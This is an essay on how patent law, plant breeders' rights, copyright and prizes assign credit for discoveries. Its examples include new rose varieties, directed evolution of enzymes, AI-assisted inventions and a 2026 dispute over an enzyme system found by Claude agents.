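The US Congress first allowed patents on plants in the Plant Patent Act of 1930. The Act covers anyone who has "invented or discovered and asexually reproduced" a distinct new variety. Asexual reproduction here means growing new plants from cuttings or grafts, so each is a genetic copy of the first.

Henry Bosenberg, a gardener in New Jersey, received the first plant patent in 1931 for a climbing rose called New Dawn. It began as a mutation in an older rose that flowered once a year. Bosenberg did not cause the mutation, which made the plant flower repeatedly.

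The Senate committee that examined the bill compared a new plant with a new mineral. The committee said that the mineral forms in nature without help, but a variety that turns up in cultivation is unique and won't spread in nature without help. For example, a mutation on one branch of a rose dies with the branch unless somebody takes a cutting. The committee was treating the grower as the variety's author because the grower caused it to survive.

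Noticing a plant and propagating it isn't always enough to earn a patent. In 2012 the Federal Circuit, the US appeal court for patent cases, refused Walter Beineke plant patents on two white oaks in the yard of a house. Beineke had recognised that the trees had unusually good timber and had propagated them, but they were more than a century old and he had played no part in producing them. The court held that the 1930 Act protects only plants that arose from the applicant's own breeding or growing, and that the oaks didn't fall under a 1954 amendment that added newly found seedlings.

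The US Patent Office treats finding a plant and reproducing it as two steps of one invention. If one person finds the plant and another propagates it and confirms that the copies are identical, they are joint inventors. A nursery that only takes cuttings to order is not an inventor.

Plant patent protection also depends on descent. In 1995, in a dispute over an early-flowering heather, the Federal Circuit held that a plant patent covers only plants grown asexually from the patented one. A grower who independently produces an identical heather can sell it. This ruling fits the intuition that two fanciers who produce the same variety in the same spring have each bred their own birds.

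Many other countries follow the *International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants* (1991) of UPOV, the intergovernmental union that oversees plant breeders' rights. Under the Convention, a breeder is "the person who bred, or discovered and developed, a variety". According to UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on the Definition of Breeder*, merely finding a variety or propagating an existing one unchanged doesn't earn a breeder's right.

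Suppose a farmer finds one wheat plant with unusually strong straw. Its seeds may produce some plants with strong straw and some with weak straw, so the farmer sows them, discards those with weak straw and repeats this for several years. A protected variety must be uniform and must keep its characteristics as growers multiply it, so the development required for protection can consist largely of further selection. The amount required may vary between countries because UPOV's notes are not legally binding, as the Quaker United Nations Office (2013) pointed out.

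The Convention also covers people who select from one another's varieties. Anyone may breed from a protected variety without permission. But someone who selects a mutant that keeps the variety's essential features needs the original breeder's permission to sell it, even though they can hold a right in the mutant themselves. Both people have a claim, without anyone having to calculate their shares. A similar rule for AI would let a company claim credit for one good edit to a rival's agent while the rival kept its own claim.

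None of these rules requires the breeder to have planned the variety, so a lucky grower gets more credit under them than the earlier comparison between the first fantail fancier and later ones would suggest. Someone who only wrote a benchmark gets less credit. That person resembles a club that sets a show standard. The club influences every breeder who wants a prize, but it doesn't find or develop a variety.

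### Having the idea

An ordinary US patent belongs to whoever conceived the invention, meaning whoever formed a "definite and permanent" idea of the complete, working thing. In a 1994 case about the HIV drug AZT, the Federal Circuit explained that the inventor needs a particular solution, "not just a general goal or research plan".

Scientists at the company Burroughs Wellcome had thought of using AZT against HIV but couldn't test it on the virus in human cells. Two scientists at the US National Institutes of Health could, so the company sent them a sample without telling them what it was. Their test showed that the drug worked. The court held that the test did not make them inventors on five of the six patents, because the company's scientists already had the complete idea, and finding out that an invention works comes after conception.

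This case is a problem for anyone who wants to credit the people who write tests. The government scientists supplied and ran a test that the company needed, and they got the decisive result. But they tested a single candidate that someone else had proposed, whereas an enzyme chemist starts with thousands of unknown variants.

Judges treat conception differently when nobody can foresee what an experiment will produce. In 1991 the Federal Circuit decided a patent case about the gene for erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. Edward Fritsch had thought of a search strategy before Fu-Kuen Lin at Amgen used a similar one to isolate the gene. The court held that Fritsch's plan was not conception of the gene. When inventors can't picture a substance well enough to tell it from others until they have it, they conceive it only when the experiment succeeds. Lawyers call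 this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice.

The doctrine fits directed evolution. Chen and Arnold could not have described their ten substitutions in advance, so under it they conceived the final enzyme only once they had made it and knew what it was. Their screen was the search strategy, and they could be inventors of the enzyme because they completed the search and recognised the result.

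An idea is hard to distinguish from a hope, even when everyone involved is human. The University of California and its partners have long disputed with the Broad Institute over who first invented CRISPR gene editing in plant and animal cells. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit held that the Patent Office's board had wrongly required the California team to know that its idea would work. *A “Bare Hope of A Result”* (Sherkow, 2025) criticises the decision as self-contradictory and in tension with the rule that an inventor needs more than a bare hope of success.

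### When the idea comes from an AI

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit ruled that only a human being can be an inventor under US law. Stephen Thaler had applied for patents on a food container and a flashing beacon, and named an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor of both. The court relied on the Patent Act's description of an inventor as an "individual". It did not decide whether a person can patent something they invented with an AI's help.

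The Patent Office tried to answer that question in February 2024 by applying the test for joint inventorship. At least one person had to have contributed significantly to the invention's conception. Giving an AI a general goal or recognising the value of its output was not necessarily enough, but someone who designed or trained a system to produce a particular solution to a specific problem could qualify as an inventor.

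The Office withdrew all of this in November 2025. Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the ordinary conception standard applies whether or not an inventor used AI, and AI counts as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The test for joint inventors now applies only to collaboration between people.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Rich and Borella (2025) note that both versions rest on the same court decisions and describe the difference as one of emphasis, with examiners now instructed to be more favourable to applicants. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it a significant policy shift. In March 2026 they were still advising inventors on how to follow the new guidance. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, recommends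 making sure that at least one person conceived each claimed element of the invention.

Suppose a self-improvement loop produces a patentable feature like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine's winning lineage, which made an agent check whether its solution had altered anything besides test files. The person who wrote the benchmark would probably not be the feature's inventor, because they had only a goal, an agent that fixes more bugs. Even Fritsch, who had a specific plan for finding the gene, was not its inventor.

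An engineer who reads the winning agent's code, works out what the check does and confirms that it helps has a better claim to be the inventor. Chen and Arnold also had to examine the winner to learn which mutations it had, and nobody would name the copying process as the inventor. If a language model is merely a tool, the engineer appears to be in the same position as Chen and Arnold.

However, the model's output may have described the whole idea in plain English before the engineer saw it. A person who gets a complete idea from a colleague isn't its inventor, and calling the model a tool doesn't explain why getting the idea from a model should be different. If the engineer didn't conceive the feature either, nobody can patent it.

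The benchmark's author would have a stronger claim if the test had hinted at the solution, for example with an instruction to check for missing changes before finishing. The author might also be able to patent a new method of testing. But when the benchmark states only the goal, the person who understands the winning variant has a stronger claim under patent law than the person who defined winning, which is the opposite of what the comparison between shepherds and hawks suggested.

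### Choosing pictures and arranging them

Copyright protects how somebody expresses an idea, so the author needs control over the form of the finished work. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that writing prompts (instructions to an AI) doesn't by itself give people enough control over what current systems produce. The Office compared revising and resubmitting a prompt to rerolling dice, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over each one.

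Choosing the best AI output doesn't make someone its author. The US Copyright Office likened this choice to curating a living garden. In 2011, a US appeal court refused copyright in a wildflower display in a Chicago park, partly because so much of what visitors saw was the work of nature. In 2023, the Office refused to register a prize-winning picture that Jason Allen made with at least 624 prompts, because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim.

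A person who selects and arranges several pieces can still hold copyright in the arrangement. The US Copyright Office accepted Kristina Kashtanova's claim to copyright in the text of a comic book and in the selection and order of its AI-generated images, but not in the images themselves. It also accepts copyright in a person's changes to an AI's output if the changes are creative enough.

The comparison with dice works well for repeated sampling, where each attempt is independent of the last, but less well for Picbreeder, where each picture a user picks to breed from changes what the program offers next. Someone who steers a picture through fifty generations has much more control than someone who picks one of fifty unrelated pictures. A court could still find that control insufficient for copyright, since the user chooses a direction without drawing any of the lines. Someone who writes a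 benchmark has even less control and would have little basis for claiming copyright in code that the loop produced.

### A Nobel Prize for a way of selecting

Frances Arnold received half of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "for the directed evolution of enzymes". George Smith and Gregory Winter shared the other half for phage display, a method of selecting proteins that viruses carry on their surfaces.

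The citation credits Arnold with a method and doesn't name any enzyme it produced. The prize is therefore consistent with Arnold's own account, in which the starting enzymes come from nature and the mutations from chance. A similar prize for AI might go to whoever devised an especially good self-improvement loop, but it wouldn't settle who deserves credit for any particular agent.

### The enzyme system that Claude picked out

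In autumn 2026, scientists argued over a case in which an AI did most of the selecting. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude agents, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found an unusual set of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The set includes a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that makes DNA from an RNA template. A partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats lie beside it, in a layout that resembles part of CRISPR.

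According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, discarding all but about one in 10,000 before people took over. Nature had produced all the variants, and Claude spotted an unusual one, as a pigeon fancier does.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain why the discovery took more than filtering. An ordinary search program sorts genes by features listed in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody anticipated. Experts can spot these oddities but can't read billions of sequences. Records of the search show that Claude noticed the repeats by looking directly at the DNA. On this account, the agents had the good eye that Darwin admired in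 breeders.

Anthropic's descriptions of the human role differ. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. According to the technical report, the search ran without human intervention, but people directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

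Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the system was essentially the same as one his team had been studying for four years. The team had not published its work but had shared some of it with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

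Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking the work. Recul reports that he finds it more plausible that the search relied on human guidance and earlier scientific knowledge considerably more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin similarly described such systems as good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more willing to credit the agents, because they had worked from a broad direction and judged for themselves what mattered in the data.

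Anthropic's documents support part of Mestre's view. Yoon and colleagues chose to search among reverse transcriptases, and biologists already knew that bacteria often have partner proteins and RNA-producing DNA next to these enzymes. The people who chose the target therefore contributed something like Arnold's choice of a starting protein. The company also says a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory. None of this shows that anyone told the agents to look for these repeats.

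It would also help to know how many searches the scientists tried. If they had run twenty with different prompts and announced the one that found something, they would have done more selecting than a description of that run suggests. The records of one search can show how an agent noticed the repeats, but not how people came to run it.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic's scientists showed that infected bacteria copy the repeats into separate short RNAs, but nobody knew what the system was for when the company announced the find.

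The history of CRISPR offers some support for this objection. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues reported the first CRISPR repeats in 1987 without knowing their function. The 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna for developing a way to edit genes with CRISPR. But the later work built on the 1987 observation, and the prize doesn't imply that the observation was worthless.

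If Mestre's team in Copenhagen found the system first, Claude's agents could still have found it independently. The agents would then deserve causal credit for their own result, but less for making the system known to science, because Mestre's team would probably have published it eventually. Comparing the dated drafts with Anthropic's search records would help establish who was first, but not how much the agents owed to the people who directed and trained them.

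### Credit that doesn't follow causes

Patents reward conception, and plant breeders' rights also reward the labour of developing a discovered plant into a stable variety. Copyright rewards judgement only where it shows in the form of the work. Lawmakers wanted each rule to encourage a particular kind of contribution, and people can greatly affect a result without making that kind of contribution.

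Under the UPOV Convention, the "breeder" can be the employer of the person who bred the plant, so a company can be the legal breeder of a rose that none of its directors has ever seen. In the United States, if two people independently invent the same machine, the patent normally goes to the first to file an application, even if the other did the same work only a week later.

Prizes have similar limits. Pim Stemmer shared a major engineering prize with Arnold in 2011 for directed evolution, but died in 2013. The Nobel rules exclude people who have died, so his absence from the 2018 citation is not evidence of how much he contributed.

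Many scientific journals refuse to list AI systems as authors for a different reason, which is that authors have to answer for the work. An agent could therefore do most of a search and still not be listed. The title of Yoon and colleagues' report credits autonomous agents with the discovery, but all six listed authors are people.

The ruling in *Thaler v. Vidal* doesn't establish whether the machine, DABUS, came up with the food container. The judges had to decide what the word "individual" means in the Patent Act, and they could do that without settling how the container was invented.
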